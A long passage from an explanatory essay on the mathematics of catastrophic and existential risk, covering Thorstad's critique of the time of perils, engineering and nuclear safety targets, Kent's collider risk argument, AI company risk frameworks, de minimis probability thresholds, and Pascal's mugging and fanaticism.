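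Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As societies get richer, further consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In the model, the risk rises at first and later falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the risk in the model comes from consumption, while the dangers that worry most people come from new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. And the model assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer others to pay.

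Settling other planets would help against some hazards, but according to Harris's *Summary* of the paper (2023), Thorstad thinks it would do little against engineered diseases or hostile AI. Many people expect a time of perils because they think safe advanced AI will bring other risks under control, and a reader of the summary complained that Thorstad leaves this argument, the main one, to a footnote. Another reader replied that lowering every risk to almost zero for the rest of time sounds like wishful thinking.

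Wei Dai asked the opposite question in the same discussion: what could keep the risk at 10% per century for ever? Once a civilisation has discovered nearly all possible technology, new inventions should no longer surprise it, and it can build defences against the dangers it knows. Wei Dai thinks there is perhaps a 20% chance that some threat exists that no affordable defence could stop. Both this estimate and the assumption of constant risk are guesses, but the question is a good one for anyone who relies on that assumption. The omission of AI leaves Thorstad's case for doubting later safety incomplete, though it doesn't affect his claim that the case for enormous value depends on later safety.

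### Measures that last

People could also act now to lower later risk permanently. In the simple model, permanently halving a 20% risk raises the value of the future from 4v to 9v. Ord suggests a constitution for humanity that would hold each generation to a shrinking share of a fixed total risk. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today could still control risk in millions of years, when no generation can punish a later one for breaking the rules. Even a few careless generations would be very hard to make up for. If the aim is an average risk of one in a million per century and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, the next 100,000 generations would have to run no risk to compensate.

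The effect of a measure can also be temporary, whereas the simple model assumes that a disaster prevented this century will never happen. Vasco Grilo, in the discussion that Mathers started, suspects that most work to prevent extinction would only postpone it. If the same disaster happens a century later, the measure has gained only one century, however safe the world would otherwise have been. A temporary ban on a dangerous technology could have this effect, unless people use the delay to make the technology safer.

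### A small chance of a very safe future

Critics of Thorstad often grant that lasting safety is unlikely but argue that a small chance of it is enough. Suppose a planner sees a 99% chance that the risk will stay at 20% per century and a 1% chance that it will fall to one in a million per century from the next century on. Getting through this century is worth 5v in the first case and one million v in the second, or about 10,000v on average. One further nine this century then adds about 1,800v, compared with 0.9v if the risk is certain to stay at 20%. The most hopeful estimate dominates this average because the length of the future depends on one divided by the risk, whereas the worst estimate can dominate when engineers average estimates of a failure probability.

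If the planner gives the safe future only a one-in-a-million chance, the value of the nine falls to about 1.1v, hardly more than if the planner gave that future no chance. The safe future accounts for most of the nine's value only if its chance is much larger than the later risk that would remain in it.

Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that preventing extinction now can still be very valuable even if later risks remain. Suppose there is a 10% chance that near-perfect safety is possible and, if it is, a 10% chance that humanity would reach it after escaping the present danger. Preventing extinction is then only about 100 times less valuable than it would be if safety were certain, which matters little if 10⁵² people might one day live. The blogger sees no reason why the chance of a good future should shrink in exact proportion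 to its size. One reader replied that bigger promises are usually less likely to be fulfilled.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes a related criticism. Thorstad had argued that the time of perils is probably false, but Chappell points out that a 1% chance of it could be enough. Thorstad answered on his blog later that month, in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). The versions of the hypothesis that give the largest values combine four claims:

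- the risk is now very high, perhaps 10% to 20% per century
- it will drop dramatically within a few centuries
- it will drop by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000
- it will then stay low, without exception, for a million or a billion years

Thorstad says it isn't obvious that the combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵. Anyone can name a scenario with vast consequences, such as a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever. Most such scenarios must be extremely unlikely because they exclude one another. He wants arguments for the 1% before anyone uses it in a calculation.

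In the comments, Chappell replied that he had been explaining how expected value works, not defending a particular probability, and that Thorstad can't simply assume his own starting beliefs are neutral. David Mathers added that the carols are a poor comparison because they are a much more specific prediction, and because people generally want to avoid dying, which gives them a reason to aim for low risk and to keep aiming for it. Thorstad said he states no probability because his arguments wouldn't support one.

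Chappell is right that a large pay-off can still matter when the hypothesis behind it is probably false. Thorstad is right that the conclusion needs some evidence for the 1% figure. Mathers's point that people want to survive is some evidence, but it doesn't show that they can lower the risk 100,000-fold.

Thorstad also warns against repeating the same reply. A longtermist may concede that lasting safety has only a 1% chance, then that a huge population has a 1% chance, and so on. Four such concessions would reduce Bostrom's 100 million lives to one. But multiplying the chances assumes that they are independent. A civilisation spread across many stars would be both harder to destroy and more populous, so if safety and a large population each have a 1% chance, the chance of both might be nearly 1%. Starting from 10⁵² lives would allow many more concessions, but the argument would then rely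 on ever smaller chances of ever larger futures.

### How long it lasts, and how low later risk falls

The disagreement is about how long a reduction lasts and how low the risk falls afterwards. Suppose this century's risk is 20% and each of three measures would cut it tenfold to 2%, adding one nine of safety. The first measure only postpones a disaster to the next century. The second prevents the disaster, and the third also cuts the risk tenfold in every later century.

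| Later risk per century without the measure | Postpones the disaster | Prevents it this century | Adds a nine in every century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.18v | 0.9v | 45v |
| 1% | 0.18v | 18v | 900v |
| 0.1% | 0.18v | 180v | 9,000v |
| 1 in a million | 0.18v | 180,000v | 9 million v |

The permanent measure is worth fifty times as much as the one-off measure in every row, so a planner can choose between those two without knowing the later risk. Choosing between the one-off measure and helping people alive today is much harder, because the one-off measure's value depends heavily on the later risk. This century's risk can't exceed 100%, so if the 20% estimate is too low, correcting it could make the one-off measure at most five times as valuable. If later risk is one in a million rather than 20%, the measure is worth 200,000 times as much.

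## Is any probability of catastrophe low enough to ignore?

No aircraft, bridge or power station is perfectly safe, so regulators have to decide how much risk to accept. Some philosophers go further and defend a de minimis threshold, a probability below which people may treat a risk as zero. Both ideas work fairly well for ordinary accidents, but they cause problems when one accident could kill a large part of humanity or when there are a great many small risks.

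### What engineers have to achieve

The limits and targets below come from engineering standards and safety regulations.

| Standard | What has to be rare | Highest probability | Exposure | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation guidance (AC 25.1309) | One kind of catastrophic system failure in an airliner | 1 in a billion | Flight hour | 9 |
| US highway bridge code (AASHTO) | Failure of a main structural part | 1 in 4,300 | 75 years | 3.6 |
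| US nuclear safety goals | A plant accident killing a given person who lives nearby | About 1 in 2 million | Year | 6.3 |
| UK guidance on nuclear waste sites | Serious harm to a person in the most exposed group | 1 in 100,000 | Year | 5 |
| US rocket launch rules | Death or serious injury of a given member of the public | 1 in a million | Launch | 6 |

The last column can't be used to rank these industries because their exposures differ too much. The bridge target is spread over 75 years, which makes it 5.5 nines per year, so it is stricter than it looks next to the others. The nuclear goal is a percentage. A plant may add at most 0.1% to people's existing risk of accidental death, which for Americans is roughly 5 in 10,000 a year.

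The aviation figure covers one kind of failure, such as losing all the flight controls. Regulators started with a total limit of one catastrophic failure per ten million flight hours across all of an aircraft's systems. They assumed about 100 kinds of failure and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion flight hours. An airliner that flew 60,000 hours at the total limit would have a 0.6% chance of a catastrophic failure, or 2.2 nines.

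Only the British guidance contains something close to a de minimis threshold. An operator whose site poses a risk between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year has to keep looking for ways to reduce it, but may stop if the risk is below one in a million.

### A limit for one death and a limit for everyone

The American launch rules contain a second limit, on the expected number of people whom a launch kills or seriously injures. That number may be at most 0.0001. For an ordinary rocket, which can hit only a few people, the two limits are similarly strict. But imagine a launch that had some chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. Under the limit for individuals, the chance could be as high as one in a million, because nobody's own risk would be any higher than that. Under the limit on expected casualties, it could be at most

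0.0001 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 80 trillion.

The two limits differ by a factor of 80 million because the first takes no account of how many people would die together.

Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, accused physicists of overlooking this when they reassured the public about the RHIC collider. The group behind the 1999 strangelet analysis had put the chance that ten years of experiments would destroy the Earth below 2 in 100 million. That is 7.7 nines of safety, and an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year is about as small. Kent multiplied it by the six billion people then alive:

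0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths.

A second group's most cautious limit, about one in 100,000, allowed 60,000 expected deaths. In an earlier draft, the group had said that a one-in-10,000 limit on the chance of destroying the planet left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it.

The first group also claimed that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, which is 50 million runs of ten years each. If the risk were as high as their limit, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be 63%.

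The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability of catastrophe by the world's population. Kent replies that nobody would have approved the RHIC collider if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people. Risk analysts usually assume that people are averse to risk, and that losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one. On those assumptions, a 2-in-100-million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths.

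Some moral philosophers would not accept that step because they limit how far small risks to many people can add up against a certain harm to a few. But Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, argues from within that tradition that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people rather than the certainty of the same harm to a few.

The physicists' figures were upper limits, so the true risk could be far lower. If current theory is right, the risk is exactly zero. Kent objects only that the limits could not reassure anyone without the theory.

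### Fifteen nines a year

To find out what would be reassuring, Kent starts from the British guidance on nuclear waste. He reads it as ruling out a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people, or 0.000005 expected deaths a year. If society tolerates the same expected loss from a larger disaster,

highest tolerable probability = tolerable expected deaths ÷ deaths in the disaster.

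Every tenfold increase in the number of deaths therefore calls for one more nine.

| Deaths in the disaster | Highest tolerable probability per year | Nines per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in a million | 6 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 200 million | 8.3 |
| 1 million | 1 in 200 billion | 11.3 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 1.6 quadrillion | 15.2 |

Kent rounds the result to 15 nines a year. He raises it to 22 if we also count the people who would otherwise live during the next billion years, but that figure depends on the long and safe future that Thorstad questions. The invented system, which could kill a million people and has two nines a year, would need more than nine further nines to meet the standard.

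A cost-benefit planner would also want more nines against a worse disaster, but only as long as each extra nine was worth what it cost. A fixed limit applies however much it costs to meet. Kent concedes that this criticism is partly fair, because a collider may lead to discoveries that save lives. At $10 million a life, avoiding 120 expected deaths would be worth $1.2 billion, and a government might decide that the physics was worth more. Kent says the government should then openly argue that the benefits justify the risk, and not call the risk negligible.

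Other critics told Kent that such strict limits would bring science to a halt. He thought it was too early to say, since hardly anyone had tried to meet them. He also thought that more theoretical work and a cautious series of trial experiments could almost certainly have tightened the bounds on the risk from RHIC. He may be right about colliders, but fifteen nines is far beyond what anyone can show by testing, and few arguments are reliable enough to support it.

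Some officials preferred to compare artificial risks with natural ones. The chance that an asteroid large enough to wipe out humanity will hit the Earth is between one in 100 million and one in a billion per year. By the "asteroid test", an experiment is acceptable if its risk is below the lower of those figures. Kent objects that unavoidable risks don't normally excuse avoidable ones. Everyone alive will probably die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not defend itself by citing the number of deaths from other causes. The asteroid risk isn't even unavoidable, because people are working on ways to deflect asteroids.

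Kent mainly demands that people agree on an acceptable risk before an experiment, and that experts with no stake in it take part in the decision. He knows of one earlier case in which someone named a figure. In a 1959 interview, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of that size equals roughly 7,000 expected deaths. The calculations made at the time contain no such probability, and Hans Bethe, who worked on the bomb, thought that Compton had made it up.

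### What AI rules and companies require

AI developers and their regulators have mostly set limits on capabilities rather than on risk. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies are expected to estimate the probability and severity of serious harms and to define measurable tiers of risk based on what their models can do. They may add risk estimates to the tiers, but the code sets no maximum probability. California's law on frontier AI defines a catastrophe by its size, as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

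The companies' own policies are similar. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve and describes their aim as keeping risks at "an acceptable level". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), before release a system with "High" capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI (2026) announced that it had built its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with the EU code and Californian law, on the same foundation.

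The capability levels affect what companies do. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model after finding that the model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. But a capability level determines when a company needs stronger safeguards, not how often those safeguards may fail. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and one accepts a 1% chance of severe harm per year while the other accepts one in a million. Both could sincerely say that they had sufficiently minimised the risk, although the risks they accept are four nines apart.

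Safety cases could close this gap. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

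The proposal's requirements concern procedure. 卜淑情 explains in a detailed Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, that another staff member would write a dissenting report looking for flaws in the argument, and that each senior reviewer could veto the run. Training would also stop automatically if nobody answered a priority alert in time. Neither this report nor The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* mentions a maximum failure probability. The Indian Express article adds that the guidelines don't cover deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted that the plan would be enough but thought that fully carrying it out would be a huge improvement.

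OpenAI's later statements follow the same pattern. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes checking at each stage whether OpenAI's combined protections are "sufficient" for a model's capabilities and access. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a further OpenAI proposal for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits would be numerical and based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity measures a model's ability, though, and doesn't show how likely the model is to cause a disaster. OpenAI's chief scientist also acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between laboratories.

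Some researchers do want limits on the risk itself. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggested in 2024 that companies should state how much risk would be too much. Nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably, so they would have companies use that figure to set capability thresholds and base decisions mainly on those thresholds. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has asked companies to prove that their yearly risk of losing control of AI is no more than one in 100 million, a level he compares with the requirements for nuclear reactors. If losing control would kill everyone, that limit still allows 80 expected deaths a year. This risk is far lower than some AI researchers and executives estimate today, but Kent would not call it negligible.

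### The case for ignoring some risks

In the 18th century, the French naturalist Buffon proposed that people should treat any chance below one in 10,000 as zero. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying in the next 24 hours and doesn't worry about it. In the 20th century, the mathematician Émile Borel suggested cut-offs of one in a million for decisions in an individual's life and one in 10¹⁵ for matters on the scale of the whole Earth. The second figure happens to match Kent's limit.

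The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that every decision has some probability, perhaps a different one each time, below which a rational person may ignore an outcome. He calls such probabilities rationally negligible. His reason is that making decisions is a practical activity, and practical activities have tolerances. An engineer who orders a bolt, for example, states how far its length may be off, because nobody can make one of exactly the right length. The comparison is weaker for catastrophes, because engineers choose a tolerance so that an error within it won't matter, while an outcome's low probability puts no limit on how bad it can be.

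Bradley Monton gives a different reason for ignoring tiny probabilities, which is that we only live once. Gamblers who play the same game millions of times can expect their results to approach the average, but nobody lives long enough to experience most one-in-a-trillion events. He lets each person choose the threshold below which to ignore a probability, and sets his own at about one in two quadrillion.

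The table applies these cut-offs to a disaster that would kill eight billion people. For each cut-off, it gives the expected deaths from a risk just small enough to ignore.

| Cut-off | Probability | Nines | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 800,000 |
| Borel, for an individual | 1 in a million | 6 | 8,000 |
| Asteroid test (per year) | 1 in a billion | 9 | 8 |
| Borel, for the Earth | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 15 | 0.000008 |
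| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | 15.3 | 0.000004 |

If we count only people alive now, the last two cut-offs seem harmless, but they are so low that they would hardly ever affect a real decision. Buffon's and Borel's cut-offs for ordinary life would affect many decisions and would let a planner ignore thousands of expected deaths.

Buffon's example also shows how much depends on the length of exposure. A daily risk of one in 10,000 adds up to 3.6% over a year, and people of 56 buy life insurance.

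In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith gives a reason for ignoring probabilities below some threshold, and his reason doesn't depend on limited time or short lives. Many people believe that no number of mild headaches could be as bad as one death. If they also count every possibility of death, however small, they can't drive to a pharmacy to fetch painkillers for a friend, because the drive might have a one-in-ten-million chance of killing somebody and no amount of relief could make up for that. If they ignored probabilities below one in five million, they could go. Likewise, someone who thinks that no benefit could make up for human extinction would have to oppose any activity that might conceivably cause it, unless some probabilities are small enough to ignore.

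### Cutting a risk into pieces

Any probability can be split into smaller ones, which is a problem for every fixed threshold below which risks may be ignored. Martin Smith imagines ten million identical pills, one of which is poisoned while the rest cure headaches. Under his threshold of one in five million, you may give a friend a random pill, because the chance of poisoning is one in ten million.

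Now suppose that ten of the pills are poisoned. The chance that your friend dies is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But you could describe the danger as ten separate outcomes, one for each poisoned pill. Each has a chance of one in ten million, so you could ignore all ten and hand over a pill, even though only the description has changed.

Grouping equally bad outcomes together might help. The ten deaths then count as one outcome, and you may not hand over a pill. But if the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second two, the third three and so on, the outcomes are not equally bad. We then count them separately, the probability of each falls below the threshold, and you may hand over a pill even though more lives are at stake.

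Suppose instead that we divide outcomes as finely as possible. Each harmless pill is then a separate outcome with the same one-in-ten-million chance. All ten million outcomes fall below the threshold, so we would have to ignore everything that could happen.

Chad Lee-Stronach proposes comparing each outcome with the most likely one and ignoring it only if it is far less probable. This prevents the collapse, because the most likely outcome always counts. But which outcomes you may ignore still depends on how you describe them. If "your friend gets a painkiller" is a single outcome, with a probability of almost 100%, each poisoned pill is about ten million times less likely, so you may ignore it. But you can't ignore any poisoned pill if every painkiller is a separate outcome, because each poisoned pill is then as likely as any other pill.

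Someone who wanted to dismiss a real hazard could usually find a way to describe it as many separate possibilities, each improbable enough to ignore. The chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe this year might be one in 10,000. Splitting that chance according to the minute in which the catastrophe begins gives 525,600 possibilities of about one in five billion each.

### Ten thousand risks of one in two million

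Small risks can also be separate from the start. Suppose 10,000 independent hazards each have a one-in-two-million chance this year of killing a million people. Each has 6.3 nines of safety, so a planner with a threshold of one in a million would ignore every one. But the chance that at least one strikes is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5%,

or 2.3 nines. That is 5,000 times the threshold, and it amounts to 5,000 expected deaths a year. If the hazards belong to 10,000 different laboratories, each laboratory can truthfully report that its own risk is below the threshold.

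A single hazard that carried this risk every day would reach the same 0.5% after 27 years.

Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson use this kind of case against every version of the de minimis principle. If a machine is certain to kill one person picked at random from ten million, each person's risk is only one in ten million, so a planner who applies the threshold person by person will ignore a certain death. Adding the risks together before applying the threshold would avoid this, but the planner would then have to find and estimate all the tiny risks that the threshold was supposed to let them ignore. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that the principle either lets people ignore risks that they shouldn't, or is unusable for people with limited time and information.

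### Trades that lose money for certain

Petra Kosonen objects that people who ignore small probabilities can also be led into a sure loss through a series of reasonable-looking steps. Suppose someone ignores risks below one in a million and otherwise values her life at $10 million. She is protected against some danger. A trader offers to sell her a bet on a coin toss for $1. If the coin lands heads, she receives $10 but loses her protection, which exposes her to a 1.5-in-a-million chance of death.

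Before the toss, her overall chance of dying from the bet is 0.75 in a million, so she counts it as zero. Paying $1 for an even chance of $10 looks like a bargain, so she accepts. If the coin lands tails, she loses $1. If it lands heads, her risk is now 1.5 in a million, which she does count, and removing it is worth $15 to her. She buys the protection back from the trader for $12, losing $3 overall. Either way, she ends up with the protection she began with and less money.

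A person who counted the small risk all along would have turned down the bet, because it adds $7.50 of expected harm for an expected gain of $4. The woman could also avoid the problem by foreseeing that she would buy the protection back. Or she could resolve not to buy it back, but she would then have to live with a risk that she should take seriously under her own rule. Kosonen considers several such responses and still thinks the problem counts heavily against ignoring small probabilities.

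Real planners rarely meet traders like this one, but they often make decisions in stages. A government could approve a research programme because the chance of disaster looks negligible, then pay heavily for safeguards once early results double its estimate of that chance.

### Abnormality instead of probability

Martin Smith's own remedy is to decide which risks to ignore by a measure other than probability. He calls a risk small in the normic sense if the bad outcome would be abnormal, meaning that it would need some special explanation. If a sober driver in a sound car has a fatal crash on a short trip, there should be such an explanation, perhaps that the brakes failed or somebody ran into the road. But if you hand someone a random pill from a pile that contains poison, the pill's being poisoned would need no special explanation.

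Under Smith's measure, dividing a risk into smaller parts doesn't make it ignorable. Suppose you spend an hour without protection in a quarantine ward and have an 80% chance of catching the disease. Your chance of catching it in any particular second is only about 0.02%, so someone who ignores risks below one in a thousand could ignore every second, and therefore the whole hour. But an infection in the first second would need no more explanation than an infection at any other time, so by Smith's measure you may not ignore the risk in any second. After setting aside the abnormal outcomes, Smith weighs the rest by their ordinary probabilities.

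The first problem is that equally probable risks are treated differently. The drive to the pharmacy and the pile with one poisoned pill both have a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone, but you may ignore only the risk from the drive. You couldn't ignore the poisoned pill even if the pile held a trillion pills.

Smith's abnormality criterion also fails to account for how risks add up. In his system, the event that at least one of several things happens is exactly as abnormal as the least abnormal of them. So if each of the 10,000 hazards would need a special explanation, the event that at least one strikes is abnormal too, and a planner may ignore the whole 0.5% risk. With ten million such hazards, the probability that at least one strikes would be 99.3%, and the planner could still ignore them all. Smith allows people to count abnormal risks if they wish, but that offers no guidance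 on when they should.

His measure would also be hard to apply to advanced AI, which has no long record of normal behaviour. People who expect training to work would think a catastrophe needed explaining, while people who expect very capable systems to have harmful goals by default would not. The two groups would disagree about whether the risk may be ignored, for much the same reasons that they disagree about its probability.

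### Applying the threshold to the total

Another repair still uses probability to decide what to ignore, but applies the threshold to the total probability of many outcomes. In a version called tail discounting, a planner ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the very worst and the very best, up to a fixed total probability. With ten poisoned pills and a threshold of one in five million, you could ignore two pills but would have to count the other eight. Dividing the outcomes into smaller pieces makes no difference, because the pieces stay in the same part of the ranking.

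The table shows how the various rules would treat the 10,000 hazards, with a threshold of one in a million.

| What the planner ignores | Expected deaths that still count |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5,000 |
| Each hazard below the threshold | 0 |
| All the hazards, if their total is below the threshold | 5,000 |
| The worst one-in-a-million slice of results, over all the hazards together | About 4,998 |
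| Abnormal outcomes, if every disaster would be abnormal | 0 |

Tail discounting hardly changes the answer here, but it can change it completely when the risk is extinction. If one hazard has a one-in-two-million chance of killing all eight billion people, and nothing else could do as much harm, tail discounting ignores the entire danger, which is 4,000 expected deaths. The planner would also need to consider all the hazards together, because applying tail discounting to one hazard at a time would ignore all 10,000 hazards, just as the simple threshold does.

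It is also unclear which risks to include in the total. If the total includes everything that might destroy humanity, it is far above any proposed threshold, so no risk would ever be negligible. Ord's estimates alone come to 17% for the next hundred years. If the total includes only the risks from one decision, a company can get under the threshold by splitting a large decision into many small ones.

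Aviation regulators avoid both problems by treating the total risk as a budget and dividing it. A regulator could do the same for AI by allowing all frontier training runs together a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per year. If ten companies each made 100 runs that year, each run would get a share of one in a billion. A company would gain nothing by splitting a run in two, because each half would get half the share. But somebody would have to set the total, count the runs and decide who gets how much. Each company would then have to show that each run's chance of catastrophe was no more than one in a billion, which nobody can currently do.

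A planner can also let the threshold fall as the harm rises, as Kent does. Lee-Stronach and Martin Smith both accept that the threshold may depend on the stakes. A threshold that falls in exact proportion to the harm is a limit on expected loss, and it makes sense to ignore a risk when thinking about it would cost more than it could save. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing a million people has an expected cost of $10, which is less than the cost of a meeting to discuss it. A one-in-two-million chance has an expected cost of $5 million, so a $10,000 study would pay for itself if it had better than a 1-in-500 chance of leading to the hazard's removal. The same test would hardly ever let a planner ignore a risk of extinction if the loss included trillions of future lives.

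## Do enormous stakes justify acting on tiny probabilities?

If there is no upper limit on how bad a disaster can be, a planner who goes by expected loss can't ignore disasters just because their probability falls below some threshold. Some philosophers accept this, while others conclude that expected value is the wrong guide when probabilities are tiny and stakes are vast. In debates about real catastrophes, though, people often don't say which probability they think is tiny. It could be the chance of the catastrophe, the change that a measure makes to that chance, or the chance that one person's contribution makes the difference.

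Suppose AI has a 5% chance of killing all eight billion people this century, and a $1 billion research programme would lower that to 4.9%. If the programme can't cause a disaster itself, it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing one. A donor who gives $1,000 pays for a millionth of the programme. If every dollar reduces the risk equally, her gift has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the disaster.

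| | Probability | Lives × probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | 5% | 400 million |
| The programme prevents this | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
| The donor's gift makes the difference | 1 in a billion | 8 |

A campaigner who quotes 5% and a sceptic who quotes one in a billion can both be right. The sceptic's figure would fall to one in 100 billion if the donor gave only $10, but the danger would be the same and so would the value of each dollar. The programme and the donor both save one expected life for every $125. (The programme is an invented bargain, far cheaper than the measures on Shulman and Thornley's list.)

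### Pascal's mugging

In a story called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with something much more valuable. You think the chance that he'll keep his word is one in a quadrillion. He then promises two quadrillion times what the wallet is worth, so if you go by expected value, you should hand it over. The name refers to Blaise Pascal, who argued in the 17th century that even a small chance of eternity in heaven outweighs any earthly reward.

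You could answer the mugger that bigger promises are harder to believe. If doubling the promise at least halves the chance that he'll keep it, the expected value never rises. That may be enough reason to refuse him, but it doesn't help when the odds are fixed in advance.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) gives a version about charitable giving, called Dyson's Wager. You have $2,000 to donate. One charity will certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria. The other studies how to build computers out of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is a tiny chance, which could be as low as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, that your gift to the second charity would lead to infinitely many blissful lives on such computers. The research still has the higher expected value, and would even if the malaria charity could save a billion people.

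Philosophers call the view that enormous stakes can justify acting on tiny probabilities fanaticism. In Wilkinson's definition, for any probability above zero and any guaranteed benefit, there is some finite benefit so large that a chance of getting it with that probability is better than the guarantee.

### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Most people want to reject fanaticism, but *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that this is hard to do. In its example, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but has a 0.1% chance of not working. You accept, and he offers a hundred years for another small drop in the odds. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

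| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 6,904 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁴ | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks excellent, yet after 50,000 of them you will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for comparing uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features:

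- recklessness: giving up any guaranteed benefit, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one
- timidity: sometimes refusing a slight drop in probability however much the benefit would grow in return
- non-transitivity: denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C

The proof has the same structure as the story. Under a theory that isn't timid, some increase in the benefit always makes up for a slightly lower chance of getting it. Repeating this trade enough times lowers the chance from certainty to any level above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. This is recklessness, which is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism.

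Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity. That would be an awkward solution, because someone who prefers each ticket to the one before, but the first to the last, could pay a small fee for every exchange and end up with the ticket they started with. Most of the argument is therefore about whether to be reckless or timid.

### A limit on how good an outcome can be

The best-known way to be timid is to put an upper limit on utility, the number that a decision theory assigns to an outcome to represent how desirable it is. For example, suppose the utility of saving N lives is

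N ÷ (N + 10 billion).

This value is nearly proportional to the number of lives saved when that number is small, so saving 2,000 people is almost exactly twice as good as saving 1,000. But it never reaches 1, however many lives are at stake. The table shows how many lives saved with certainty would do as much good as the donor's one-in-a-billion chance.

| Lives at stake | Without a limit | With the limit |
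|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 8 | 4.4 |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 | 9.9 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10 million | 10 |

If utility is bounded, counting the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's calculation as well as people alive today roughly doubles the gift's value. Without the bound, counting them makes the gift more than a million times as valuable. So bounded utility can remove most of the far future's influence and still leave a strong case for preventing a catastrophe now.

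Under the formula, the smallest chance worth taking depends on what you give up for it. If you could instead save 1,000 lives for certain, the chance must be at least about one in ten million, but if you could instead save only one, the minimum is about one in ten billion.

Beckstead and Thomas object that a timid theory makes our choices depend on people we can't affect. Suppose astronomers learn that ten trillion happy people live in a distant galaxy, and the formula counts them too. Utility is then already close to its limit, so saving 1,000 lives here adds far less than before. Saving any larger number also adds less, but its value shrinks by a smaller proportion. The smallest chance that can beat saving 1,000 lives for certain therefore drops from one in ten million to one in ten billion. It seems absurd that news from another galaxy should change how much risk a charity on Earth takes.

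Another of their arguments concerns a theory on which no benefit with a 9.9% chance can be better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The argument treats the latter as a raffle with a 10% chance of winning, where the prize is that the 1,000 are saved. A prize that saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 the rest of the time is surely better, since it almost always saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer. This step can be repeated, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. After 1,000 steps, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody, yet the theory implies that it is no better than the original raffle.

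Bounded utility can still favor strange bets on tiny probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that its happy past is a fabrication. If the past really was happy, utility is already near its limit, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. The theory may therefore rank helping everyone below an action that helps only a few people, and only in the unlikely event that the past was fabricated.

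### A gamble better than anything it can pay

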